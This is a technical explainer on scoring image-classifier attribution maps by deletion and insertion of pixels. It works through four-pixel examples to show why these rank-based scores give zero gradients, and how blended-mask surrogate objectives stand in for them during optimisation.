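# Optimising image attribution maps against pixel-removal scores when pixel rankings have no gradient

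## Scoring an attribution map by the pixels it ranks highest

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list, such as goldfish, submarine or bald eagle. It computes these probabilities using millions of trained parameters, and nobody can tell by reading those parameters why a particular image got its label. An attribution map is an attempt to explain this for a single image by giving each pixel a number for how much it mattered to the classifier's output. Researchers usually display the map as a heat map over the image, with red for the pixels that mattered most.

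In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a photograph of several sheep for which the network ResNet50 also predicted a cow. Their map for the class "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suspected that the training data held few black sheep, a guess that can be checked.

Different methods, however, produce different maps for the same prediction. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compare fourteen methods and note that there is no ground-truth map to score them against. Human judgement is a poor substitute. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a network relies on the road to predict "car", a map that highlights the road is right but scores worse when compared with a box that a person drew round the car. With a handwritten 3, the blank paper on the left can matter, since a stroke there could turn the digit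 into an 8 or a 9. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) use this case in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to argue that a neat outline of the digit does not explain the prediction. These researchers want maps to be faithful, meaning that a map should reflect what drives the classifier's output, whether or not a person would have used the same pixels.

### Replacing pixels, and why in groups

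To test faithfulness, evaluators usually remove the pixels that rank highest in the map, run the classifier again and record the target output, written φ. This is the probability of the class being explained, normally the class that ranked first on the original image. Some papers, including one by Gevaert and colleagues, instead record the logit, the raw number that the network computes for a class before the final softmax step converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Scores based on logits have no fixed range, whereas an average of probabilities always lies between 0 and 1.

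An ordinary classifier cannot accept an image with holes in it, so the evaluator "removes" pixels by replacing them with values from a second image of the same size. This is the reference image R, which many papers call the baseline. R may be black, a single mean colour, a blurred copy of the original, or random noise. None of these is neutral. A pixel that was already close to the mean colour hardly changes when the mean colour replaces it. Flat patches and noise introduce fine detail that was not in the original, which can push the altered image outside the range of the training data, where the classifier's output can be arbitrary. Blurring reduces that problem but may leave the removed pixels' information in place.

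Removing individual pixels from a photograph one at a time would show very little. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 of them, and most look much like their neighbours. Gevaert and colleagues note that removing a single pixel takes away very little information while the surrounding ones are intact. Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can usually handle a small blurred patch, because the surroundings and the remaining blur supply the missing detail. Single-pixel tests also fail when pixels matter only in combination.

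Evaluators remove pixels in groups, but N pixels have 2^N subsets, far too many to test for any real photograph. They therefore use the map to choose the groups, sorting the pixels by their map values and testing the top 1%, the top 2% and so on. If the map is faithful, removing these groups should lower the output more than removing other groups of the same size.

### Fractiles and the two scores

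Let M be the map and q a fraction between 0 and 1. The upper fractile u_q(M) is the set of pixels that make up the top fraction q of M's ranking, and the lower fractile l_q(M) is the set that makes up the bottom fraction q. (Some papers say "quantile".) Write x[S→R] for the image x after the pixels in the set S have taken their values from R. Then:

deletion score of M = average over q of φ( x[u_q(M)→R] )

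insertion score of M = average over q of φ( x[l_q(M)→R] )

Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first. With a good map, the output collapses early, so a lower score is better. Insertion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and keeps the top fraction 1−q. With a good map, the output stays high even when little of the image is left, so a higher score is better. It is called "insertion" because the same sequence run backwards starts with only the reference image and puts the original pixels back, most important first.

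In both formulas, q is the fraction of the image that R replaces. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) uses this convention in its current version, dated November 2026. The first version defined fractiles differently, so anyone who mixes formulas from the two versions will replace the wrong pixels.

The definitions don't specify which values of q to average over. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define both scores over every possible number of pixels, from 1 to N. Following this definition exactly takes 50,176 runs of the classifier for one score on one image of the common size, and in practice people use fewer. *READ* (2026), on video attribution, uses 14 fractions spaced a sixteenth apart. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, draw the numbers of pixels at random and show that the resulting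 average is correct in expectation.

For any grid, both scores depend only on the order of the values in M. Doubling every value in a map, or adding ten to each, leaves its scores unchanged. This dependence on order alone is also why the scores provide no useful gradient for optimising the map by gradient descent.

### Four pixels, worked through

A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take an image of four pixels, x = (1, 1, 1, 1), and a black reference, R = (0, 0, 0, 0), so that a pixel equals 1 if it stays and 0 if R replaces it. Let the target output be

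φ = 0.7·x₁·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.1·x₄

φ is 1 on the full image and 0 on the reference. Pixels 1 and 2 add 0.7 to φ when both are present and nothing when only one is, as two halves of a face might. Pixels 3 and 4 each make a small contribution of their own.

A map's insertion score is the average of φ when the top 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels are kept, which correspond to q = 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. A map that ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 produces the outputs 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so it scores 0.65, the highest score possible for any order of the four pixels. A map that ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2 produces 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, so it scores 0.45.

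Testing pixels one at a time produces the losing order. Keeping only pixel 3 against the black reference gives 0.2, keeping only pixel 4 gives 0.1, and keeping only pixel 1 or only pixel 2 gives 0. The resulting order is 3, 4, 1, 2, which puts the most important pair last.

The deletion score is the average of the four values of φ obtained by replacing the top 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels (q = 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1). The table adds a third ranking.

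| Ranking | φ with the top 1, 2, 3, 4 kept | Insertion (higher is better) | φ with the top 1, 2, 3, 4 replaced | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.175 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.10 |

The ranking 1, 3, 4, 2 has the best deletion score of any order but a worse insertion score than either of the other two rankings. Pixel 2 contributes nothing to the output once pixel 1 is removed, so the output falls fastest when pixel 2 is removed last. Insertion starts from a black image, and the output rises fastest when pixel 2 is added right after pixel 1. The best map therefore depends on which score one picks, even with four pixels and a simple formula.

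### Origins, and a tangle of names

The deletion score originated with a procedure that Samek and colleagues called region perturbation. It generalised an earlier test by Bach and colleagues that flipped single pixels in binary images. Samek's group worked with colour photographs and replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant and stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They chose random colours because they considered a region highly relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the output. They compared three kinds of map with a random order on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, did best on all three collections. Maps built from the size of the output's gradient did worse than the random order on one collection.

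Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, went back to replacing pixels rather than squares. They replaced them highest-ranked first, in random order and lowest-ranked first. The output fell fastest in the highest-first run, as expected if the map ranks pixels well, and they used the area under the output curve from that run to compare variants of their method. Later writers credit this paper with the fractile form of the score, though the word "fractile" does not appear in it.

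The terms "deletion" and "preservation" come from a slightly different exercise in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017). The "deletion game" is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the output drop sharply, and the "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the output high. Each game produces one region and needs a threshold for how far the output must fall or how much of it must remain. Averaging over all fractions removes the need for that threshold, and *REVEX* (2024), a study of explanations for video classifiers, prefers the averaged scores for this reason.

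Petsiuk and colleagues then introduced deletion and insertion as a pair of metrics that plot the class probability on the vertical axis and use different references. They started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image because pixels put back on a flat canvas have sharp edges that can form an accidental shape. An oval patch, for example, may get the label "balloon" whatever is inside it. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring a small region often fails to lower the class probability. Møller and colleagues still follow this arrangement.

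"Most relevant first" (MoRF) is the order in which the deletion score replaces pixels, and "pixel-flipping", the term in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), refers to the same procedure. "Least relevant first" (LeRF) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels first. Replacing the bottom 30% leaves the top 70%, so LeRF is the same as insertion if R is the same in both, and *READ* omits the LeRF score for that reason. "Preservation" also means insertion when it refers to an average over fractions.

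When φ is plotted against the fraction of pixels replaced, from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is just the average value of φ. Samek's group instead reported the area *over* the curve, which is the average drop in output, so a higher number meant a better map.

Gevaert and colleagues equate insertion with least-relevant-first deletion, but the averages differ by one endpoint. The insertion average includes the untouched image, while the deletion average includes the bare reference instead. For the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 in the toy case, replacing one to four pixels from the bottom gives 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, an average of 0.40, compared with an insertion score of 0.65. This difference of 0.25 between the averages would be negligible in an image with 50,176 pixels instead of four.

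Møller and colleagues state that the insertion score equals one minus the deletion score when the same replacement method is used throughout. This holds under their definition, in which the "deletion" curve removes the least relevant pixels first and records the loss, but not under the usual definition of deletion. In the toy case, the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 scores 0.65 and 0.175, which do not sum to one, and the ranking with the best deletion score has the worst insertion score in the table.

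A score such as 0.65 also means little without its protocol. Zhang and Mcmillan ran one optimiser on the same 500 photographs with two references, scoring each set of maps against the reference used to make it. The average insertion score was 0.682 with an all-zero reference and 0.888 with a blurred one. In their comparisons, they recomputed every method with the same images, target class, fractions and reference. Scores taken from different papers rarely share all of these settings.

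Researchers disagree about how well these scores measure faithfulness. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) call insertion and deletion the most popular metrics of their kind. They scored more than fifteen attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 images and found that changing only the reference changed how the methods ranked.

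## Why the score cannot be optimised by gradient descent

Suppose we want the map with the highest insertion score for one photograph, with the reference and the grid of fractions fixed. Four pixels have only 24 possible rankings, few enough to try by hand, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 factorial, a number with more than 214,000 digits.

Gradient descent is the usual method for a problem with this many unknowns. The gradient contains one derivative for each pixel's value in M, which is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. The optimiser moves all the values slightly in the direction that raises the insertion score or lowers the deletion score, then computes a new gradient and repeats. Neural networks learn their parameters this way. The method is practical because backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through a computation, produces all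 the derivatives at once with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. For the insertion and deletion scores, however, all these derivatives are zero at almost every map.

### From map to score, step by step

Schinagl and colleagues write the replacement of pixels as a formula. After sorting the map, they build a mask m for each number k from 1 to N. A mask is an array that sets how much of each pixel to keep, and here it holds a 1 for each of the top k pixels and a 0 for all the others. Applying it gives the altered image

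z = m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙R

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Averaging φ(z) over the N masks gives the insertion score. For deletion, x and R trade places in the formula.

Backpropagation goes through these steps in reverse. If one of the N outputs rises by 0.01, the average rises by 0.01/N. The method used to train the classifier's parameters also gives the derivative of φ with respect to each input pixel, and z is linear in the mask, with slope x − R at each pixel. The gradient with respect to the mask therefore exists, and it is informative. In the four-pixel image with only pixel 1 kept, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the derivatives of φ with respect to its four entries are 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The largest derivative is for pixel 2, which is the best one to add.

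The trouble comes at the link between the mask and the map. By the chain rule,

∂(score)/∂Mⱼ = average over k of Σᵢ (∂φ/∂zᵢ) · (xᵢ − Rᵢ) · (∂mᵢ/∂Mⱼ)

The last factor is the rate at which pixel i's entry in the mask changes as the map's value at pixel j changes. That entry is either 0 or 1. As pixel i's own value in M falls, its entry stays at 1 until the pixel drops out of the top k, then jumps to 0.

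### Fractile membership as a step function

It may seem that some gradient should still get through by way of the cut-off, since the value a pixel needs in order to make the top k itself depends on the map. Writing the mask as a formula settles this. Let t_k(M) be the midpoint between the k-th and the (k+1)-th largest values in M. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation*, build their selection rule for recommendation systems around the same midpoint. Then

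mᵢ = H(Mᵢ − t_k(M))

where H is the Heaviside step function, equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The pixels for which H gives 0 make up the lower fractile l_q(M), with q = 1 − k/N. (When k = N the mask keeps everything and needs no cut-off.) Differentiating gives

∂mᵢ/∂Mⱼ = H′(Mᵢ − t_k(M)) · (∂Mᵢ/∂Mⱼ − ∂t_k/∂Mⱼ)

The bracket is often nonzero. Raising either of the two map values next to the cut-off raises the cut-off by half as much. But H′ multiplies the bracket, and H′ is zero everywhere except at the origin, where *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is undefined. A pixel sits exactly on the cut-off only if the k-th and (k+1)-th values are equal.

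For M = (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and k = 2, the cut-off is 0.65 and the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). Raising M₃ to 0.6 raises the cut-off to 0.70. Pixel 2 is now 0.10 above the cut-off and pixel 3 is 0.10 below it, where both distances were 0.15 before. H still gives 1 for pixel 2 and 0 for pixel 3, so the mask does not change.

Neural networks contain other functions that lack a derivative somewhere. The rectified linear unit, a very common component, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. Networks still train well with it because it has a slope on one side of the kink, whereas H is flat on both sides of its jump.

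### Constant within each ranking

The zero gradient can also be proved without the chain rule, for any classifier, differentiable or not. If no two values in a map are equal, let g be the smallest gap between any two of them. Changing every value by less than g/2, in any combination of directions, cannot change their order. The same ranking gives the same masks, altered images, outputs and score. The score is therefore constant in a region around the map, and its gradient there is zero.

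The exceptions are maps with ties. Each pair of pixels has a boundary, the set of maps that give both pixels the same value. Four pixels have six boundaries, which divide the space of maps into 24 regions, one for each ranking. With 50,176 pixels there are about 1.26 billion boundaries, but they take up no volume, so a map of random real numbers has probability zero of lying on one.

At a boundary the score can jump, and the size of the jump has a simple formula. Suppose pixel a ranks just above pixel b, and S is the set of pixels that rank above both. When b overtakes a, only one of the N masks changes: the one that kept S and a now keeps S and b. Writing φ(S) for the output when only the pixels in S remain, the insertion score changes by

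(1/N) · [φ(S ∪ {b}) − φ(S ∪ {a})]

Pixels 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the toy formula, so swapping them in the ranking never changes the score. The 24 rankings have only ten different insertion scores, from 0.35 to 0.65.

To see the steps, fix three values of the map and vary the remaining one, so that M = (0.9, 0.8, M₃, 0.1).

| M₃ | Ranking | φ with the top 1, 2, 3, 4 kept | Insertion score |
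|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.625 |
| between 0.1 and 0.8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.65 |
| between 0.8 and 0.9 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.525 |
| above 0.9 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.575 |

At 0.8, pixel 3 replaces pixel 2 as the pixel kept alongside pixel 1, so the output with two pixels kept falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The formula multiplies this difference by a quarter, so the score drops by 0.125.

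The score also rises, falls and rises again as M₃ increases. An optimiser that starts at M₃ = 0.95 and tries slightly lower values gets 0.525 first, and has to cross the worst stretch to reach the best one. The deletion scores on the same four stretches are 0.2, 0.175, 0.125 and 0.25, so the stretch with the worst insertion score has the best deletion score. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) points out that any computation that picks the top k entries of a list also combines flat stretches with sudden switches.

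When pixels tie, the score depends on how the software orders equal values. At M₃ = 0.8, the score is 0.65 if pixel 2 comes before pixel 3 and 0.525 if it comes after. According to the documentation of PyTorch's sorting function, *torch.sort*, tied elements are guaranteed to keep their original order only if the "stable" option is set. Real maps can contain many ties, even though ties have probability zero among random real numbers. If a map is exactly zero over half the image, the ranking within that half depends on the sorting function. If an optimiser starts from a map with the same value everywhere, every pixel is tied at the start.

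### Sorted values and sorted positions

A sorting routine returns both the sorted values and the indices that record where those values came from. For M = (0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.1), the sorted values are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.1, and the indices are 1, 3, 2 and 4. If M₃ rises from 0.85 to 0.86, the second sorted value also rises by 0.01, but the indices don't change. The common explanation for the problem, that sorting is non-differentiable, is therefore only half right.

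Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) distinguish sorting from ranking in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. The sorted values are a piecewise linear function of the input. Away from ties, their derivatives form a permutation matrix, in which each sorted value has derivative 1 with respect to the input it came from and 0 with respect to the others. The ranks are piecewise constant, so their derivatives are zero or undefined.

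PyTorch returns sort indices as integers, and its *Automatic differentiation package* supports only floating-point and complex numbers, so the indices cannot carry a gradient. The sorted values can carry one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, describe the backward pass as "unsorting" the gradient, which means sending each derivative back to the pixel whose value it belongs to. Their method sorts a mask at every optimisation step and still gets useful gradients because its penalty on the mask's area uses only the sorted values.

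The insertion score uses only the indices, so as long as pixel 3 stays second, changing its value from 0.85 to 0.86 doesn't affect the score. Paulus and colleagues list sorting, along with rounding and comparisons, as an operation with zero gradients. This is correct for the indices but not for the sorted values. A test of a sorting routine that finds a nonzero gradient therefore doesn't show that the insertion score has one, because that gradient comes from the sorted values.

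### Rescaling the map

Doubling every value in a map M, or adding ten to each, does not change its score. Neither does applying any strictly increasing function f to every value, because f(Mᵢ) is greater than f(Mⱼ) exactly when Mᵢ is greater than Mⱼ, so the ranking stays the same. For example, the maps (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and (1000, 0.8, 0.79, −5) both have an insertion score of 0.65, although a heat map of the second would show one bright pixel and three dark ones.

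A perfect insertion score therefore wouldn't show how much more pixel 1 matters than pixel 2. There is also never a single best map, because infinitely many maps produce each best ranking.

The function must be strictly increasing, which rounding is not. Saving a 224 by 224 map as an ordinary greyscale image leaves 256 levels for 50,176 pixels, an average of 196 pixels per level. Pixels that had a definite order become tied, so the saved copy may score differently from the original.

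### Finite differences and finer fractions

If backpropagation returns zeros, one could try to estimate the slope by finite differences instead. This method raises one value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. At M₃ = 0.5, with h = 0.1, the result is zero, which is the true derivative but does not help. Closer to a tie, the result depends on h. At M₃ = 0.79 it is −3.1 for h = 0.02, about −5.7 for h = 0.011, and zero for h = 0.005. As h shrinks, the estimates grow in size until the step no longer reaches the tie, and then drop to zero, whereas for a smooth function they would converge to the slope.

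Estimating the gradient with two evaluations of the score per pixel also takes too much computation. A photograph of 50,176 pixels needs 100,352 evaluations for a single gradient. That requires about five billion runs of the classifier if the score covers every possible number of removed pixels, and about half a million if it covers only five fractions.

Researchers in web search met this problem much earlier. They judge a search engine by the order in which it returns documents, and Burges, Ragno and Le observed in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that the usual quality measures depend on the engine's scores only through the sorted order, so their derivatives are zero or undefined. Yue and Burges (2007), in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for Learning to Rank*, tested whether averaging over many queries would smooth out the steps. They took a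 trained network, varied one weight at a time and plotted the average quality over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The curve became smoother with more queries, but seen close up, even the average over 10,000 had visible jumps and many small local optima.

Yue and Burges also tried a finite-difference method that shifts all the weights at once in random directions and needs as few as two evaluations, however many weights there are. Its theoretical guarantee requires a function that is three times differentiable. On data from a commercial search engine, a network trained this way scored 0.677 on held-out queries, against 0.707 for one trained with LambdaRank. LambdaRank, developed by Burges and colleagues, replaces the missing gradient with a hand-designed rule. Yue and Burges found the smoothing encouraging and expected that larger datasets might eventually be enough.

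The hope that averaging will smooth out the jumps probably does not carry over to a map for a single image. In web search, thousands of queries share the same weights, and the score for each query jumps at different values of those weights. The score of a map optimised for one photograph can be averaged only over the fractions of pixels removed. Averaging over more images would not help backpropagation anyway, because the average of zero gradients is zero.

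Using more fractions makes the score's steps smaller, but the derivative on each step is still zero. With five fractions, the score depends only on which of six bands of the ranking each pixel falls into. Swapping two pixels within a band has no effect, while swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking but on opposite sides of a band boundary can change the score by as much as 0.2. With all 50,176 pixel counts, any swap of adjacent pixels in the ranking can change the score, but by at most 1/50,176, or about 0.00002. No grid of fractions can be finer than this, since the smallest possible spacing is one pixel. Drawing the fractions at random doesn't help, because the score for each draw still depends only on the ranking.

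*Fast LapSum* (2026) describes a smooth substitute for top-k selection that works on a million entries, so image size is not what blocks the gradient. Another approach keeps the binary mask but, in the backward pass only, replaces the step function's derivative with that of a smooth curve. When Zhang and Mcmillan tried this, their maps had far lower insertion scores than those they made with masks that could take any value between 0 and 1.

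## Replacing the sequence of images with one blended image

The attribution map can itself serve as a mask with values anywhere between 0 and 1, which avoids the step function. A pixel with a value of 0.9 keeps 90% of its original colour and takes the other 10% from the reference image. The classifier runs once, on the blended image m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙R. The classifier's output changes gradually as the map's values change, so backpropagation returns a useful gradient.

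Fong and Vedaldi made this substitution in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, and new methods still build on it. The model's output on the blended image is a surrogate objective, a differentiable function that researchers optimise in place of the score they care about. A map that does well on the surrogate may do badly on the insertion or deletion score, as an example with four pixels can show.

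### The two games as objectives

Fong and Vedaldi turned the preservation and deletion games into minimisation problems over the mask. Writing z for the blended image:

preservation game: minimise λ·Σᵢ mᵢ − φ(z)

deletion game: minimise λ·Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + φ(z)

The number λ sets the penalty per pixel. In the preservation game, it penalises the pixels the mask keeps, because otherwise a mask could score well by keeping the whole image. In the deletion game, it penalises the pixels the mask removes. A mask value of 1 means "keep" in both games, so a deletion mask m is lowest at the pixels that matter most, and the map to display or rank is 1 − m.

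With λ = 0.15 in the four-pixel image, where φ = 0.7·x₁·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.1·x₄, the best preservation mask is (1, 1, 1, 0). It drops pixel 4 because keeping it would add 0.15 to the penalty but only 0.1 to the output. The best deletion mask removes pixel 3 and just one of pixels 1 and 2, because removing the other as well would add another 0.15 to the penalty without lowering the output further.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the two targets the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region showed part of one seal's face, with whiskers. From that fragment alone, the classifier was over 90% confident in "seal", though a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region was much larger, because it had to remove the evidence for every seal. They wanted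 one mask that met both targets, so their objective rewards a high output on the kept region and a low output on the rest.

The same scheme can use other targets. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) suggests entropy as one option for the removed-region objective, so that the mask makes the classifier as uncertain as possible instead of lowering one class's score.

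### Constant, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi define three ways to fade out a pixel. The constant operator blends the pixel with an average colour, and the noise operator blends it with a random value drawn separately for each pixel, so both blend the image with a reference image R. The blur operator replaces the pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The mask value sets the width of that neighbourhood, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

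The printed formula for the blur operator makes the blur width proportional to m, so a mask value of 1 gives the most blur. This is the reverse of the other two operators, and combining it with the objectives above would penalise the mask for the wrong pixels. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) makes the width proportional to 1 − m, which matches the convention used here.

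Changing the width of the blur also differs from Dabkowski and Gal's method, which blends the image with a blurred copy. At a mask value of 0.5, the blur operator applies a single blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, whereas blending averages the sharp original with a heavily blurred copy, so fine edges survive at reduced contrast. The two procedures produce the same image when the mask is 1 everywhere or 0 everywhere, but can give the classifier quite different images in between.

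None of the operators removes a pixel's influence cleanly. Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that blurring does not remove something as large and smooth as a mountain. A constant colour can introduce new evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which suggests grass and may raise the probability of "giraffe". They therefore drew a new replacement each time, using a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that their masks could not adapt to one kind of replacement.

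### The gradient of one mask value

For the blended image, the derivative of the output with respect to pixel i's mask value is

∂φ(z)/∂mᵢ = (∂φ/∂zᵢ) · (xᵢ − Rᵢ)

For a colour image, the right-hand side is a sum over the three colour channels. The first factor is how sensitive the output is to pixel i in the current blended image. The second is how much the pixel's value changes from the reference to the original. Their product is the rate at which the output rises as more of the original pixel i is blended in, with every other pixel held fixed. If a pixel in the original already matches the reference, the derivative is zero. This agrees with the insertion score, which doesn't change when that pixel is replaced.

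With a black reference and a mask of all ones, the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient of the output multiplied by the image. Fong and Vedaldi use a linear classifier to explain why the multiplication matters. The classifier's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every image and so cannot explain any particular one. Multiplying by the image gives large values only where the weight is large and the pixel is bright.

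In the toy image, the four derivatives are 0.7·m₂, 0.7·m₁, 0.2 and 0.1. At the mask (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) they are 0.56, 0.63, 0.2 and 0.1, which correctly puts the pair ahead of the other two pixels. At an all-zero mask they are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which wrongly puts the pair last, because restoring either of its pixels alone does nothing. Testing pixels one at a time leads to the same mistake.

The starting mask can therefore decide the result. Suppose the preservation game starts with all four values at 0.5 and λ = 0.15. Restoring pixel 1 or 2 raises the output by 0.35 per unit of mask and the penalty by only 0.15, so both values rise and gradient descent reaches the best mask, (1, 1, 1, 0). If all four values start at 0.1, restoring either pixel raises the output by only 0.07 per unit, which is less than the penalty. Both values then fall to zero, and descent ends at (0, 0, 1, 0), where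 the output is 0.2 instead of 0.9.

### The optimisation loop

Fong and Vedaldi applied the deletion game to GoogLeNet, an image classification network, using its softmax probability as the target output. They optimised a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it by a factor of eight in each direction to cover a 224 by 224 image. This required 784 unknowns instead of the 50,176 needed to give every pixel its own mask value.

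Each iteration enlarges the mask, blurs it slightly, shifts it by a few pixels at random and uses it to perturb the image. GoogLeNet then computes the class probability. Backpropagation through the network and the enlarged mask gives the derivative of the objective for each of the 784 mask values by adding up the derivatives of all the pixels that value controls. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each unknown, then updates the values. The optimisation ran for 300 iterations with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The random shifts and a further penalty on rough masks discouraged masks that trigger false responses in the network.

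The optimisation also started from a mask that already worked, the smallest centred disc whose removal achieved 99% of the drop in output that blurring the whole image would cause. Descent then had to reshape and shrink this mask, which is easier than finding one from nothing.

They called the procedure "iterated gradients". A saliency map made from one gradient describes the classifier only near the original image. Here, each iteration measures the gradient at a different blended image, so pixels that matter only in combination may show up.

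### One image in place of a whole sequence

The insertion score averages over many images, but the surrogate uses only one. It rewards the output at a single level of retained area, so the other levels have no direct influence on the optimisation.

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and Mcmillan call this substitution a coarse approximation because one perturbed image replaces the N images in the score. In the current version, they add that a single mask does not define a ranking over the full insertion curve.

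They also measured the effect of using one map, whereas their method combines maps optimised for five retained areas. On 1,000 photographs, reducing the five maps to one lowered the insertion score from 0.656 to 0.458 for the network VGG16, and from 0.732 to 0.649 for ResNet34. The deletion score changed little, improving from 0.080 to 0.075 for VGG16 and worsening from 0.121 to 0.136 for ResNet34. The loss from using a single map therefore depends heavily on the network and on which score matters more to the user.

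An insertion curve can show what share of the pixels a mask keeps. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), the curve for a set of learned masks levels off after about 50% of the pixels have been restored, which matches the masks' average value. The curve for a simple method that covers one patch at a time rose faster at the start, where the learned masks had to rank the pixels within the region they kept. The learned masks still had the better average score.

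### Magnitudes in place of order

The insertion score depends only on the order of the map's values, whereas the blended output depends on the values themselves. The map M = (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) gives a blended output of 0.7·0.9·0.8 + 0.2·0.3 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.574. Halving every value lowers the output to 0.161 but leaves the ranking at 1, 2, 3, 4, so both maps have an insertion score of 0.65.

The last two maps in this table show that the disagreement remains even when the total is fixed, so it does not arise only because halving the map also halves the amount of image it keeps.

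| Map | Sum of values | Blended output | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) | 2.10 | 0.574 | 0.65 |
| (0.45, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.05 | 0.161 | 0.65 |
| (0.55, 0.53, 0.52, 0.50) | 2.10 | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| (0.70, 0.69, 0.71, 0) | 2.10 | 0.480 | 0.575 |

The map (0.70, 0.69, 0.71, 0) keeps as much of the image as (0.55, 0.53, 0.52, 0.50) and has the higher blended output, but its ranking is worse because pixel 3 comes first. An optimiser that compared these two maps by the surrogate would choose the wrong one. Moving mask value from pixel 4 to the pair improves the surrogate, while the difference of 0.01 between pixels 1 and 3 barely affects it, even though that difference determines which pixel comes first for the insertion score.

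### Half-blended pixels

The insertion score is computed on images in which every pixel comes from either the original or the reference. A mask value of 0.5 produces a pixel halfway between the two, so the surrogate can reward the model's response to images that never appear in the evaluation.

In their first version, Zhang and Mcmillan interpret these values more favourably, as the probability that each pixel stays. The blended image then approximates an average over sharp images. This approximation is exact when every mask value is 0 or 1, because the blended image is then one of the sharp images.

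In between, the accuracy of this reading depends on the classifier. Suppose each pixel is kept or removed independently, with the probability of keeping it given by M. Pixels 1 and 2 are both kept with probability 0.9·0.8 = 0.72, so the average output is 0.7·0.72 + 0.2·0.3 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.574, which equals the blended output. The two agree for every mask precisely when φ is linear in each pixel separately, meaning that the output changes at a constant rate as one pixel fades in and the others stay fixed. φ can therefore include products of different pixels, such as x₁·x₂, but not squares.

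The reason is a standard fact about polynomials, which *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) uses for a different purpose. Given the output for every binary mask, exactly one polynomial matches all those outputs and is linear in each mask value separately. In this polynomial, the weight on each binary mask is a product of factors, mᵢ for each pixel that stays and 1 − mᵢ for each pixel that is removed, which is the probability of drawing that mask. The average output is therefore always this polynomial, and the blended output equals the average everywhere only if it is the same polynomial.

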